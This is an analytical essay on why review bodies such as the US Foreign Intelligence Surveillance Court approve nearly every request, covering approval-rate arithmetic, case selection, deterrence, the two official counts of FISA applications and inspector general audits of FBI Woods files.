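# Near-universal approval rates in the FISA court and other review bodies

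## What an approval rate measures

Many institutions require one party to get another's permission before acting. Police officers need a judge's signature to search a house, medical researchers need an ethics board's approval to recruit patients, and the US government needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap a suspected foreign agent inside the country. A reviewer's approval rate is the share of counted submissions that it approves, and it is often close to 100 percent. *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (Clarke, 2014) puts the surveillance court's rate at 99.97 percent for 1979 to 2012. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a rate of 97 percent for users of Anthropic's AI coding tool, who allow or refuse individual commands before the tool runs them.

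Critics read figures like these as the mark of a rubber stamp, meaning a reviewer who approves requests without examining them. Defenders reply that applicants know what the reviewer will accept and drop or repair weak requests before submission, so the weak versions are never counted. Both accounts predict a rate near 100 percent, so the rate alone cannot show which is correct.

### The formula

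Three quantities determine the rate. Let q be the share of submissions that are bad, in the sense that they fail the standard the reviewer has to apply. Let s be the detection rate, the share of bad submissions that the reviewer refuses or sends back. Let f be the false refusal rate, the share of acceptable submissions that the reviewer refuses or sends back. The reviewer then turns away a fraction qs of all submissions rightly and a fraction (1 − q)f wrongly, and the approval rate A is what remains:

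A = 1 − qs − (1 − q)f

Very different reviewers can arrive at the same A. The table follows 1,000 submissions through two of them.

| | Careful reviewer, few bad requests | Lax reviewer, many bad requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share bad (q) | 1% | 20% |
| Detection rate (s) | 100% | 10% |
| False refusal rate (f) | about 2% | 1.25% |
| Bad submissions received | 10 | 200 |
| Bad submissions refused | 10 | 20 |
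| Good submissions refused | 20 | 10 |
| Approved | 970 | 970 |
| Bad submissions among the approved | 0 | 180 (about 19%) |

Suppose two reviewers each approve 97 percent of applications. The first approves none that should be rejected, while almost one in five of the second's approvals is a mistake. Someone who sees only the approval rate can't tell the two reviewers apart.

Epidemiologists have long worked with the same equation. When they test a population for a disease with an imperfect test, a positive result corresponds to a refusal, the true prevalence to q, and the test's sensitivity to s. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the simplest such model has three unknowns and only one observed number, the share of positives, so the data alone cannot settle it. Someone who knows s and f from another source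 can solve for the third unknown:

q = (1 − A − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that it fails when a test is equally likely to flag healthy and sick people, because the denominator is then zero. For a rubber-stamp reviewer, s likewise equals f, so the approval rate is 1 − s whatever applicants submit, and the decisions carry no information about the quality of the submissions.

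The approval rate does limit the detection rate, the share of bad submissions that are refused. Correct refusals cannot outnumber all refusals, so the detection rate can be at most (1 − A)/q, where A is the approval rate and q is the share of submissions that are bad. If there is good independent evidence that a fifth of submissions are bad, a reviewer who approves 97 percent catches at most 15 percent of the bad ones, and one who approves 99.9 percent catches at most 0.5 percent. A very high approval rate is therefore damning when combined with evidence of many bad submissions, but the two sides usually disagree about how many are bad.

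The few refusals that a body cites as a sign of vigilance may be errors. In the table, two thirds of the careful reviewer's refusals fall on acceptable requests. This happens whenever bad cases are rare. Lewis and Torgerson give the example of a cattle herd in which just under 1 percent of animals have bovine tuberculosis. A blood test finds 91 percent of infected animals and clears 96.5 percent of healthy ones, yet an animal that tests positive has only a 20 percent chance of carrying the disease.

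A good set of approved submissions also does not show that anyone reviewed them well. *A Bayesian Model of the Litigation Game* (2015) describes a hypothetical court that decides every case by coin toss. If plaintiffs and prosecutors bring only sound cases, the court's findings of liability are still highly reliable. The coin toss does not contribute to that reliability, because the mix of guilty and innocent defendants is the same among those found liable as among those brought to court.

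### Selection before the decision

The submissions may be so good because of how cases are selected before review. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984), the classic treatment of such selection in lawsuits, argues that disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes, because the parties settle most of them and do not settle at random.

Their model places each dispute at a point on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard (set out in detail in Klerman and Lee, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, 2025). The plaintiff wins if the point is beyond the standard, and otherwise the defendant wins. Neither side knows the exact point, so each estimates it with some error. They go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more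 than the two sides would together save by settling, as a fraction of the damages.

The same disagreement about the facts matters much more near the legal standard than far from it. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation lower, they put the plaintiff's chances at 50 and 16 percent, and the 34-point gap makes a trial likely. If both estimates are two standard deviations lower still, the chances are about 2 and 0.1 percent, and the parties settle because they differ by only about two points. The cases that go to trial are therefore mostly close ones. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the tried cases cluster more tightly on both sides of the standard, and plaintiffs win about half of them regardless of what the law requires.

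Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved both the selection claim and the 50 percent limit under broad assumptions, more than thirty years after the original article. Nearly all studies find win rates at trial other than 50 percent, which does not refute a claim about a limit but makes it of little practical use. The selection claim has held up rather well. In one of the most direct tests, which Klerman and Lee describe, experts read the files of both settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a real medical error, 10 percent went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that did not. At least one study found the contrary in contingent-fee cases in New York City, where settlements and the expected value of trial awards looked almost identical. Researchers can seldom observe the chances of each outcome directly, and *Limits of Predictability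 in Civil Litigation* (2026) notes that they have had to infer them from trial rates and win rates.

Clarke extended the argument to ex parte proceedings, in which the decision-maker hears only the side making the request. With no opponent to settle with, an agency can get a warrant only by applying, so it has no reason to hold back a request it is sure to win. It does have a reason to hold back a sure loser, provided that applications take resources and it can predict the ruling. Settlement between two parties removes the clear cases at both ends and leaves a win rate somewhere in the middle. Because the agency removes only the losers, its approval rate is pushed towards 100 percent.

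Predictability is the harder of Clarke's two conditions to meet, because any set of rules has doubtful cases. But applicants who return thousands of times learn a reviewer's habits, and a reviewer who hints at the ruling in advance removes most of the remaining doubt. Clarke also looked for high approval rates where the applicant is not a government agency. Connecticut courts approved 90 percent of one-sided requests for domestic abuse restraining orders between July 2009 and July 2013, and the US patent office has granted 92 percent of 12,874 requests to re-examine a patent since 1981. These figures make it less likely that one court's high rate reflects a failing particular to its judges. They cannot show that any of these bodies examines what it approves, and Clarke concedes that a critic could credibly call other one-sided proceedings rubber stamps too.

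Priest and Klein went further and held that, with selection this strong, one can learn nothing about the law or the judges from win rates. Klerman and Lee think this is false under most plausible assumptions. Comparing win rates between decision-makers or periods can still be informative. The same should hold for approval rates. If two reviewers draw on the same pool of requests and one refuses five times as many as the other, the difference needs explaining, even though neither rate means much by itself.

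### When review deters bad requests

An agency's filtering of requests before submission may have nothing to do with the reviewer. It may have scrupulous lawyers who would submit the same requests even if approval were random. The stronger defence of a high approval rate is that the prospect of review deters agencies from submitting bad requests, and it is possible to specify when this will happen.

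Take an applicant who knows that a request is bad. Approval would bring a gain B. Refusal would bring a cost C, such as embarrassment or a loss of credibility with a reviewer whom the applicant will meet again. Applying costs k in either case. With a detection rate of s, the applicant submits the request only if

(1 − s)B − sC − k > 0

If B = 10, C = 20 and k = 1, the left side becomes 9 − 30s, which is negative when s exceeds 30 percent. A reviewer who would miss 65 percent of such requests therefore deters all of them, and only false refusals keep the approval rate below 100 percent. Applicants respond to the detection rate they expect, so a reputation for strictness can keep deterring these requests for some time after the reviewer has become lenient.

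Most of the effect in this example comes from C, the applicant's loss from a refusal. In general the threshold is (B − k)/(B + C), so it rises from 30 to 90 percent if C is zero. If k, the burden of applying, is also zero, any chance of approval makes a bad request worth sending. The reviewer must also be able to tell good requests from bad ones. The expected gain from a sound request is calculated the same way, with the false refusal rate f in place of s, and is 8.4 when f is 2 percent. If the reviewer refused half of all requests at random, the expected gain would fall to −6 for good and bad requests alike, and people would soon stop applying.

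Deterrence does not prevent errors that the applicant has not noticed. Imagine 1,000 possible requests, of which 800 are sound, 150 are bad and the applicant knows it, and 50 are bad but the applicant believes them sound. The reviewer detects 40 percent of bad requests of either kind and never refuses a good one. The applicant does not submit the 150 it knows are bad, because 40 percent is above the deterrence threshold. Of the 850 submitted, the reviewer refuses 20 and approves 830, a rate of 97.6 percent. Thirty of the approved requests are bad, compared with 120 if there were no deterrence, but a request with an unnoticed error still has a 60 percent chance of approval.

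*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run experiments, submit the product or withdraw it. The regulator can only accept or reject. She deters the worst products, but not those just below her standard. When submission costs are higher, she treats a firm's willingness to pay them as a sign of quality, so she approves more products, including more bad ones. A higher k, which could only help in the simple condition above, can therefore do harm when the reviewer draws conclusions from it.

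*Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Stephenson and a co-author, 2007) reaches a related result for an overseer that can only veto. Such oversight can raise the quality of an agency's rules, but it also leads the agency to put too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into what the overseer cannot, where one would expect unnoticed errors to collect.

Another weakness of the deterrence defence is that it can be used to explain any record, however clean. The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court (2013) raised this objection in *Shelby County v. Holder*. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, nine states, most of them Southern, and a number of counties elsewhere had to get federal approval for every change to their voting rules. The Attorney General objected to 14.2 percent of proposed changes in the first decade and to 0.16 percent in the last decade before Congress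 renewed the law in 2006. Defenders of the law attributed much of the improvement to deterrence. The majority answered that this argument would make the requirement "effectively immune from scrutiny".

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, agreed that merely asserting deterrence was not enough, and cited figures that Congress had collected. Jurisdictions had altered or withdrawn more than 800 proposals since 1982. There were 490 objections between 1965 and the 1982 renewal and 626 between 1982 and 2004, which suggests that the objection rate fell partly because submissions increased. The regions under review held less than a quarter of the country's population but produced 56 percent of the successful lawsuits against discriminatory voting rules. The majority was right that a low objection rate is consistent with both deterrence and the absence of any problem. Evidence like Ginsburg's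 can help distinguish between the two because it could have turned out differently.

### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Counting drafts as well as final submissions reveals some of the requests that applicants abandon before a final decision. If applicants send in 1,000 drafts, abandon 200 after the reviewer's comments and win approval for 799 of the other 800, the approval rate is 99.9 percent of final submissions and 79.9 percent of drafts. Neither rate counts requests that applicants gave up before showing anyone a draft.

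The time a reviewer spends on each submission limits how thoroughly they can have examined it. Nobody can check a fifty-page file in two minutes, though a recorded review time of an hour does not prove that anyone read it.

In a seeded test, someone gives the reviewer a submission known to be bad to see whether the reviewer catches it. Repeating the test often enough measures the detection rate directly, but only for bad submissions like the planted ones. Lewis and Torgerson give the same warning about medical tests, whose accuracy in the laboratory may not carry over to the people or animals that doctors or vets see.

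An audit after approval independently checks submissions that the reviewer has already approved. If an auditor checked fifty randomly chosen approvals from each reviewer in the table, they would find about nine bad ones from the lax reviewer and none from the careful one. But a reviewer who approved everything would also pass the audit if the applicants were scrupulous. A clean audit is therefore evidence that the approved submissions were good, but it does not show whether the reviewer contributed to that.

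Duplicate review gives the same submission to two or more reviewers who do not know each other's decisions. Their overall agreement rate means little, because two stamps that each refuse 3 percent of submissions at random will agree 94 percent of the time. The rate at which both refuse the same submission is more informative. It is about 1 in 1,000 for the two stamps and about 10 in 1,000 for two reviewers like the careful one. With three reviewers whose errors are independent, the method Lewis and Torgerson describe can estimate the share of bad submissions and each reviewer's error rates. Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things, which makes these estimates inaccurate.

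Finally, if applicants change what they submit after the reviewer becomes stricter or laxer, that is evidence that they respond to the review. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) applied this idea to Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and antitrust agency. Congress seldom held hearings on the agency, which could mean either that it had lost control or that its threats worked so well that it rarely had to carry them out. In the agency's cases from 1964 to 1976, when the senators on its oversight subcommittee were more liberal, a larger share fell under a newer consumer law, the Truth-in-Lending Act, and a smaller share under an older statute that protected small businesses. The agency was following its overseers even though they seldom held hearings. Such a shift shows that the overseers had influence, but not that they improved the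 agency's cases.

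## How the US surveillance court approves almost every application

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to decide when the government may wiretap or search people in the United States for intelligence purposes. The Chief Justice appoints its eleven judges from among federal district judges, for at most seven years. Proceedings are secret, and the court almost always hears only from the government.

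To approve a wiretap, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that such a power or agent is using, or about to use, the phone line or account the government wants to tap. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out both requirements in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The judge relies on the facts in the government's application.

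### From proposal to final application

Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the procedure in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If the FBI wants to wiretap a suspected spy, for example, Justice Department lawyers must send the court a proposed application at least seven days before they want a decision, except in emergencies. The proposal is nearly complete but does not yet have the senior officials' signatures that the final version requires.

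A staff attorney at the court checks the proposal against the statute, often phones the department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that lists any weaknesses. The attorney may suggest that the judge ask for more facts, shorten the surveillance or require special reports on it. One judge is on duty each week and handles most of the applications. That judge reads the proposal and the analysis and decides provisionally whether to approve it, approve it with conditions, ask for more information or hold a hearing. The staff attorney then tells the government what the judge is inclined to do.

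The government can revise the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it. If it goes ahead, it files a signed final application for the judge to rule on. The judge can still rewrite the order or add a supplemental order with reporting requirements. A judge who refuses a final application must give written reasons, but the government sometimes withdraws the application first.

The government usually knows the answer before the judge formally rules, because the court helps filter applications before they are submitted. In 2024 Congress made some of the staff's work compulsory by requiring the court to appoint attorneys to review wiretap applications. It also required the government to certify that each application is accurate and complete, and includes any information that might clear the target.

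### The record and its critics

By Clarke's figures, federal agencies made 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, and the judges denied eleven. All eleven denials came after 2002. By then the court had approved more than 15,000 applications without refusing one, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA "Denials"* (2018), and the Justice Department reported no modifications until 2001.

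The totals include renewals, which the government needs to continue surveillance past an order's expiration date. A judge who has found probable cause against someone once will often find it again, and a different judge can consult the first one's notes. Renewals therefore probably push up the approval rate, however careful the original review was.

Clarke quotes two critics of this record. Theodore Ruger wrote in 2007 that the government's success rate was "unparalleled in any other American court", and Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the rate raised a "serious question" about whether the court was doing the job Congress gave it. Ruger's comparison is doubtful, since ordinary judges approve criminal wiretaps about as often, but Donohue's question doesn't depend on it.

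Walton answered the critics in two letters to Congress in July and October 2013, soon after Edward Snowden's leaks had drawn attention to the court. He wrote that the approval rate of over 99 percent quoted in newspapers covered only final applications and left out the many that the government altered or withheld, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. The court had just begun to count these changes. From July to September 2013, 24.4 percent of the matters before it changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions, not counting corrections of typing errors. Walton wrote that he had "every reason to believe" these months were typical.

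Walton acknowledged that the number was imprecise. Most exchanges between the court and the government are informal, so someone has to judge whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone caused it. The people making that judgment worked for the court being criticized. The figure also combines changes to the facts in an application with changes to the powers granted, though the two may differ greatly in importance.

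In *FISA Court*, a report for NPR, Abramson pointed out that the letters could support either side. They describe judges who read applications and push back, but also court staff who talk to government lawyers every day and meet them as often as two or three times a week, with nobody present for the other side. This contact might make a refusal less likely, because the staff have already helped to fix the application.

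I would take the letters as good evidence against the crudest version of the charge.

The court asked for changes to a quarter of the applications, which suggests that it doesn't sign them all unread. But the letters don't cover bad requests that nobody noticed, so they can't be used to work out what share of bad requests the court catches.

### Two counts of the same year

In 2015 Congress required the courts to publish their own figures, and there have since been two official counts of the same applications. The Department of Justice (2026) reports both counts for 2025.

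The department counts only final applications. It filed 254 in 2025, including 250 for electronic surveillance. It withdrew none of the 250, and the court approved them all, modifying the proposed order in eight. The courts' administrative office also counts proposals that the government dropped because the court would not grant them, and it records changes that the court obtained at the draft stage. It counted 257 applications for surveillance or searches, of which the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The three full denials account for the difference between 257 and 254.

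These numbers yield at least five approval rates for the same court in the same year.

| What counts as an approval | Approved | Counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final surveillance application, with or without changes | 250 | 250 | 100% |
| Final surveillance application, order unchanged | 242 | 250 | 97% |
| Proposal granted at least in part | 254 | 257 | 99% |
| Proposal granted or modified, with no part denied | 239 | 257 | 93% |
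| Proposal granted as proposed | 157 | 257 | 61% |

The upper limit on the detection rate described earlier depends on which rate is used. The court refused none of the 250 final applications, so if any were bad, it detected none of them. But it changed or denied 39 percent of proposals, so it could have caught every bad proposal as long as no more than 39 percent were bad.

That calculation generously counts every modification as a bad proposal caught. The court denied 7 percent of proposals in full or in part, so if a fifth of all proposals were bad, it caught at most 35 percent of them by denying them. The true figure depends on how many of the 82 modifications fixed a serious defect, which the published statistics don't show.

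### What the categories include

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts explains its categories in its report for 2024. A modification is a substantive change to the order the government drafted for the judge to sign. The judge might shorten the surveillance, add a reporting requirement, change the description of the target or tighten the rules for handling information about Americans. In a partial denial, the judge approves some targets, places or forms of collection and refuses others. Full denials include formal refusals and applications that the government withdrew, or never filed in final form, after learning that the court would not grant them as written.

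The "granted" category is the most likely to mislead, because it includes applications that the government strengthened after a judge objected. If a judge finds the evidence against a suspected spy too weak, the FBI may add several pages of facts, and the judge may then sign the order exactly as the government first drafted it. The office records this as granted without modification because only the application changed. If the evidence is strong from the start and the judge merely asks for a progress report, the office records a modification.

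The 61 percent granted as proposed in 2025 therefore includes an unknown number of applications that the court sent back for more evidence. Walton's 24.4 percent counts such applications as changed, so it can't be compared directly with the later modification rates. By Walton's method, the share changed in 2025 would presumably be higher than 39 percent.

Some requests appear in neither count. The administrative office counts an abandoned proposal only if the government dropped it after the court had signalled a refusal. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says the office's figures treat every abandoned proposal as a denial, such as when a foreigner leaves the United States before the final application is due. Under the office's definition, that case should not appear at all. The figures also exclude requests that FBI supervisors or Justice Department lawyers stopped before the court saw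 them. If the defenders are right about filtering, these include many of the weakest requests.

### Have denials really increased?

The new count led to headlines about a sharp rise in denials. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, said in *US Courts Release Revised Report on FISA* (2017) that the court had denied more applications in 2016 than in the previous 36 years. The Washington Times (2018) reported a record 26 full and 50 partial denials in 2017, compared with 21 in the court's entire history before Donald Trump took office.

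Almost all of the jump from the old figures came from the change in counting. For 2016, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded 1,485 applications for surveillance or searches, of which the court denied eight in full and 26 in part. The Justice Department recorded 1,477 final applications for the same year and no denials, full or partial. The gap between the two totals is eight, the same as the number of full denials. The department appears to have classed any partial refusals of final applications as modifications. The administrative office did the same with partial denials in its first report, which covered only part of 2015.

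The same thing happened with the figures for 2017. emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018), a post on a national security blog, noted that the department's series still showed no denials. That series is the only one that goes back decades. The department had filed 1,349 final applications and withdrawn two. Nobody knows how many proposals the government abandoned in the 1980s or 1990s, so it is impossible to tell whether 2017 set a record for rejections.

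Comparisons within the new count are more reliable, because its definitions have changed little since 2016. The table covers applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. Its totals are lower than those in the headlines because it leaves out other powers, such as access to business records.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications decided | 1,485 | 1,372 | 307 | 257 |
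| Granted as proposed | 1,141 (77%) | 948 (69%) | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 310 (21%) | 353 (26%) | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 26 (1.8%) | 47 (3.4%) | 15 (4.9%) | 15 (5.8%) |
| Denied in full | 8 (0.5%) | 24 (1.7%) | 0 | 3 (1.2%) |

Full and partial denials together rose from 2.3 percent of applications in 2016 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and were 7 percent in 2025. Counting rules can't explain the increase between 2016 and 2017. In the Justice Department's separate figures, modifications of final applications also rose, from 112 to 154, even though the number of applications fell.

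The reason the court accepted fewer applications is less clear, because the totals fit at least two explanations. emptywheel's *The FISA Court Accepted 9% Fewer Combined Applications Last Year* (2018) suggested that the government might have been using new techniques, or asking to monitor accounts with a weaker connection to the target. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thought it plausible that judges had become stricter in response to public criticism.

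Three cases from 2017 show the government changing course to avoid closer review. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the court told the government in each case that it was considering appointing an outside adviser on a new legal question. The government dropped or changed all three requests so that the question no longer arose. The office recorded one as a modification, one as a partial denial and one as a full denial. The government may have doubted its legal position, or wanted to avoid a delay or an unfavourable precedent.

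The two counts moved in opposite directions between 2017 and 2025. The department's figures show that the share of final applications the court modified fell from 11 to 3 percent. Over the same period, the share of applications that the administrative office recorded as modified or denied rose from 31 to 39 percent. Most likely, more of the bargaining now takes place before the government signs the final version.

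The number of applications has also fallen by more than four fifths since 2016. The share needing changes went up, so either the court has become more demanding or the remaining requests are more difficult. If the government had only stopped sending its weakest requests and the court's standards had stayed the same, that share should have gone down.

The smaller caseload gives judges more time for each application. In 2016 the court received 1,752 applications of all kinds, about 34 a week. A duty judge who handled them all in a forty-hour week would have had a little over an hour for each. At the 2025 rate of about five surveillance and search applications a week, the judge would have had eight hours for each. An hour might be enough for a renewal that a staff attorney has already analysed, but it is not long for a complicated new case.

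### Clarke's explanation

Clarke argued that this court meets both of his conditions, burdensome applications and predictable rulings. The burdens include the time of intelligence officers, and the Justice Department has complained about having to divert them to paperwork. They also include the embarrassment of repeatedly making losing arguments to the same few judges.

The biggest reason the rulings are predictable is that judges share a preliminary view with the government before they rule. Without it, the government would rationally file many requests with an 80 or 90 percent chance of success, and the denials would pull the approval rate well below 99 percent. Once the government has heard that view, it can strengthen such a request until approval is nearly certain or abandon it, so few uncertain requests reach a ruling.

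Clarke called the judges' own defences "awkwardly self-congratulatory or simply wrong". James Carr, a former judge of the court, had written that the government wins because the statute sets a low standard of probable cause. Clarke replied that courts approve other secret warrants just as readily when the government has more to prove. He also doubted that the mostly Republican-appointed judges were too deferential, because the wider federal judiciary, which is more politically mixed, approves similar requests at similar rates.

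Clarke also conceded that Walton's figure cannot account for the whole record. Even if the judges would have rejected every changed application in its original form, more than three quarters passed unaltered. His explanation therefore depends on the government's lawyers having done most of the filtering before the court saw the applications. That is plausible, but his evidence for it is indirect. The figure would be the same if the court had examined a quarter of the applications closely and approved the rest with little scrutiny.

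Government lawyers have had more than thirty years to learn what the court wants, yet in 2025 it changed or refused 39 percent of what they sent. Experience alone evidently doesn't make the rulings predictable, so the court's preliminary view must account for much of the high approval rate. That view also makes a weak proposal less risky to submit, because a refusal at the draft stage is private and leaves the government free to revise. As the earlier deterrence example showed, a reviewer deters much less when refusal does the applicant little harm. The procedure that keeps weak requests out of the final count may therefore encourage the government to send more of them as proposals.

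Since 2015 the public statistics have included proposals dropped after a warning from the court, which makes these failures slightly more damaging. But the annual table doesn't name the lawyers involved, so only the court and their colleagues know who was embarrassed.

Clarke's practical conclusion still holds despite these objections. He predicted that reforms would leave the approval rate almost unchanged because the government would adjust its applications to meet the court's demands. The department's count for 2025 supports this prediction. More than a decade after he wrote, and after two rounds of reform, the approval rate for final surveillance applications was 100 percent.

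### Refusals in 2025

Two published refusals from 2025 show more clearly what the court objects to. In January it rejected an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique. The court had appointed an outside adviser because the request raised new legal questions. According to ODNI (2025), which released the opinion, the government had not shown probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the places or facilities it wanted to monitor. That showing is one of the statute's two central requirements, and the government could not fix its absence by correcting a form.

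A reader of the Justice Department's annual statistics would not learn of the refusal. The department's report for 2025 shows no denied application for electronic surveillance. The technique may have been one part of a larger application that the court otherwise approved, in which case the department would probably have called the result a modification. Or the application may have been the one left over from 2024, which the court decided in 2025 and which is missing from both years' tables of outcomes.

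The other refusal concerned Section 702, the part of the statute that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each target. The court reviews certifications, which specify the kinds of information agencies may collect, and the rules for choosing targets and handling the resulting data. In 2024 Congress added international drug trafficking to the permitted subjects, and the government submitted a new certification to cover it.

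In February 2025 the court found most of the certification lawful but rejected the National Security Agency's and the CIA's rules for keeping and searching the data. The statute requires information about Americans to be necessary to an intelligence purpose, not merely related to one, and the rules did not incorporate this stricter test. According to ODNI (2025), the government amended the rules and resubmitted the certification. The court approved it on 9 April. A count of final results would include one submission and one approval, even though the court had found that the original rules violated both the statute and the Constitution.

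Certifications are few but cover most surveillance targets. The individual surveillance orders of 2025 covered between 500 and 999 people, while ODNI estimates that the agencies targeted 349,823 under Section 702 certifications. The well-known approval rate describes the court's decisions on individual applications, so it has almost nothing to do with how most targets came under surveillance.

An approval may also come with severe criticism. EPIC has sued ODNI to obtain a court opinion that it says describes "major compliance problems" with Section 702, and says the court's order is now the only legal document allowing the programme to continue. Opinions with significant legal interpretations must undergo declassification review and become public within 180 days (The American Prospect, 2026). Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*,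 accuses the administration of breaking the law by withholding the opinion. Until the government releases it, outsiders can't judge whether the court was right to let the programme continue.

James Boasberg, who served on the court from 2014 to 2021 and was its presiding judge, denied at a privacy conference in March 2026 that it was a rubber stamp (MLex, 2026). He said that judges require changes to about 20 percent of applications before approving them. That is close to the modification rates for 2016 and 2024 but well below the 32 percent for 2025.

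Boasberg gave examples of the questions judges ask, such as how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer, or whether a suspicious contact could have been innocent. A judge who has read the application carefully can ask such questions, and they can expose a gap in the government's reasoning. They are much less likely to reveal that the FBI has left out a fact or got one wrong, because the judge has only the government's account. He also said that judges usually sign routine orders without writing an opinion, so even a declassified order may not show how closely anyone examined the evidence behind it.

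## What audits of approved surveillance applications found

A judge who hears only from the government has to trust that the FBI has reported the facts correctly. Auditors can check this afterwards by comparing approved applications with their supporting documents. The Justice Department's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the department, did this for four applications in 2019 and then for 29 more.

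### The Woods procedures

In November 2000 the surveillance court complained about errors in 75 applications from FBI counterterrorism investigations. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods procedures, a series of checks meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) explains how they work.

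The agent in charge of a case keeps a Woods file, which must contain a document supporting each factual statement in the application. If the application relies on an informant, the agent must check its description of the informant's reliability with the informant's FBI handler. The agent also searches FBI records for any criminal investigation of the target and any past work as an FBI source. A supervisor then reviews the file, and both sign a form saying they have verified every statement. Before a renewal, the agent must verify the old statements again.

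In the years the auditors examined, a manager at FBI headquarters then swore to the court that the application was true. The manager usually had no detailed knowledge of the case and relied on the signed form. The judge relied on the manager, so the application's accuracy depended on the agent and the supervisor.

### The Carter Page applications

In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The inspector general reported in December 2019 that the applications contained 17 significant errors or omissions.

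One of the most serious problems concerned Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports alleged links between the campaign and Russia. The FBI's applications exaggerated his record, implying that prosecutors had considered his earlier information reliable enough to use in court and that the FBI had corroborated more of it than it had. The Woods procedures required agents to show this description to Steele's handler, but they didn't, and the handler later said he would not have approved it. Steele's main source contradicted him on several critical points in an FBI interview, yet the FBI kept using Steele's information in renewal applications.

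The Justice Department eventually concluded that at least two of the four applications had "insufficient predication to establish probable cause". The court had approved both. The inspector general examined these applications as part of a review of a politically contentious investigation, so they can't show how often such failures occur.

### Twenty-nine more applications

To find out whether the Page case was an anomaly, auditors visited eight FBI field offices in early 2020 and picked 29 applications to monitor Americans. The court had approved all 29 between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. The eight offices had submitted more than 700 such applications in that time, out of 3,399 across the FBI. The sample matched the FBI's mix of terrorism and espionage cases but was not random, so its results cannot be generalized to the other applications. The pandemic prevented the auditors from enlarging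 the sample or examining renewals in depth.

The auditors tried to trace each factual statement to a document in the Woods file. For four applications the FBI couldn't find the original file, and in three of those cases it did not know whether one had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all 25 files they could read. The documents contradicted some statements and supported others only vaguely or not at all. The applications averaged about 20 such problems each, ranging from fewer than five to about 65.

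Some of these problems had innocent explanations. In April 2020 the court ordered the Justice Department to assess to what extent the 29 applications contained material errors, and whether any of those errors invalidated an order. FBI lawyers in the eight offices searched the Woods files, the case files and other records. The department then reported to the court 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The auditors had flagged 162 of them, and the FBI's lawyers found the other 47.

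| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | Support for a cause described as support for a particular group |
| Differs from the source document | 93 | Target said to be returning from the country under suspicion, when the document named one on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | Records check in July 2015 dated to November |
| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
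| No supporting document found | 17 | Information said to come from the target's relative, when the file mentioned only an informant |
| Wrong source of information | 15 | Informant's report described as public social media |

An error is material if it could influence the court's decision on probable cause. In one of the four material errors, the FBI told the court that a target had expressed support for an organization but left out evidence that the target was trying to provoke law enforcement officers. Two others were a claim about a financial account, supported partly by evidence several years old, and a missing statement about an informant's reliability.

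Even the two applications without reported errors violated the FBI's rules. One had no Woods file, and the other contained statements that its file did not support.

The auditors counted another 209 statements that lacked adequate support in the Woods files, although the FBI later found supporting documents for all of them elsewhere. This number matches the number of errors by coincidence.

The FBI also checked its Woods files for more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. At least 183 were missing, destroyed or incomplete, or under 3 percent. At that rate, a random sample of 29 would contain fewer than one on average, but the auditors had found four. Their sample may have been unusual, or the FBI may have undercounted. The auditors treated 183 as a minimum because the FBI's field offices had reported in so many different formats. The FBI told the court that it had accounted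 for all its Woods files, but it did not say how many its staff had just had to rebuild.

### The government's reply

The Justice Department drew a much more reassuring conclusion from the same 29 applications. In the August 2020 *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers*, Demers said all of them had a sufficient basis for probable cause. By then the department had found two material errors in hundreds of pages of facts, and judged that neither invalidated an order. It later raised the number to four but still held that none had affected a finding of probable cause.

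The department also objected to the auditors' practice of recording a fact as unsupported whenever the Woods file lacked a document for it, without giving the FBI a chance to look elsewhere. A missing document doesn't make a statement false, and the FBI often found the evidence in another file. It also compiled Woods files for the four applications that had none. The FBI added that all 29 applications predated more than 40 corrective measures its director ordered in December 2019.

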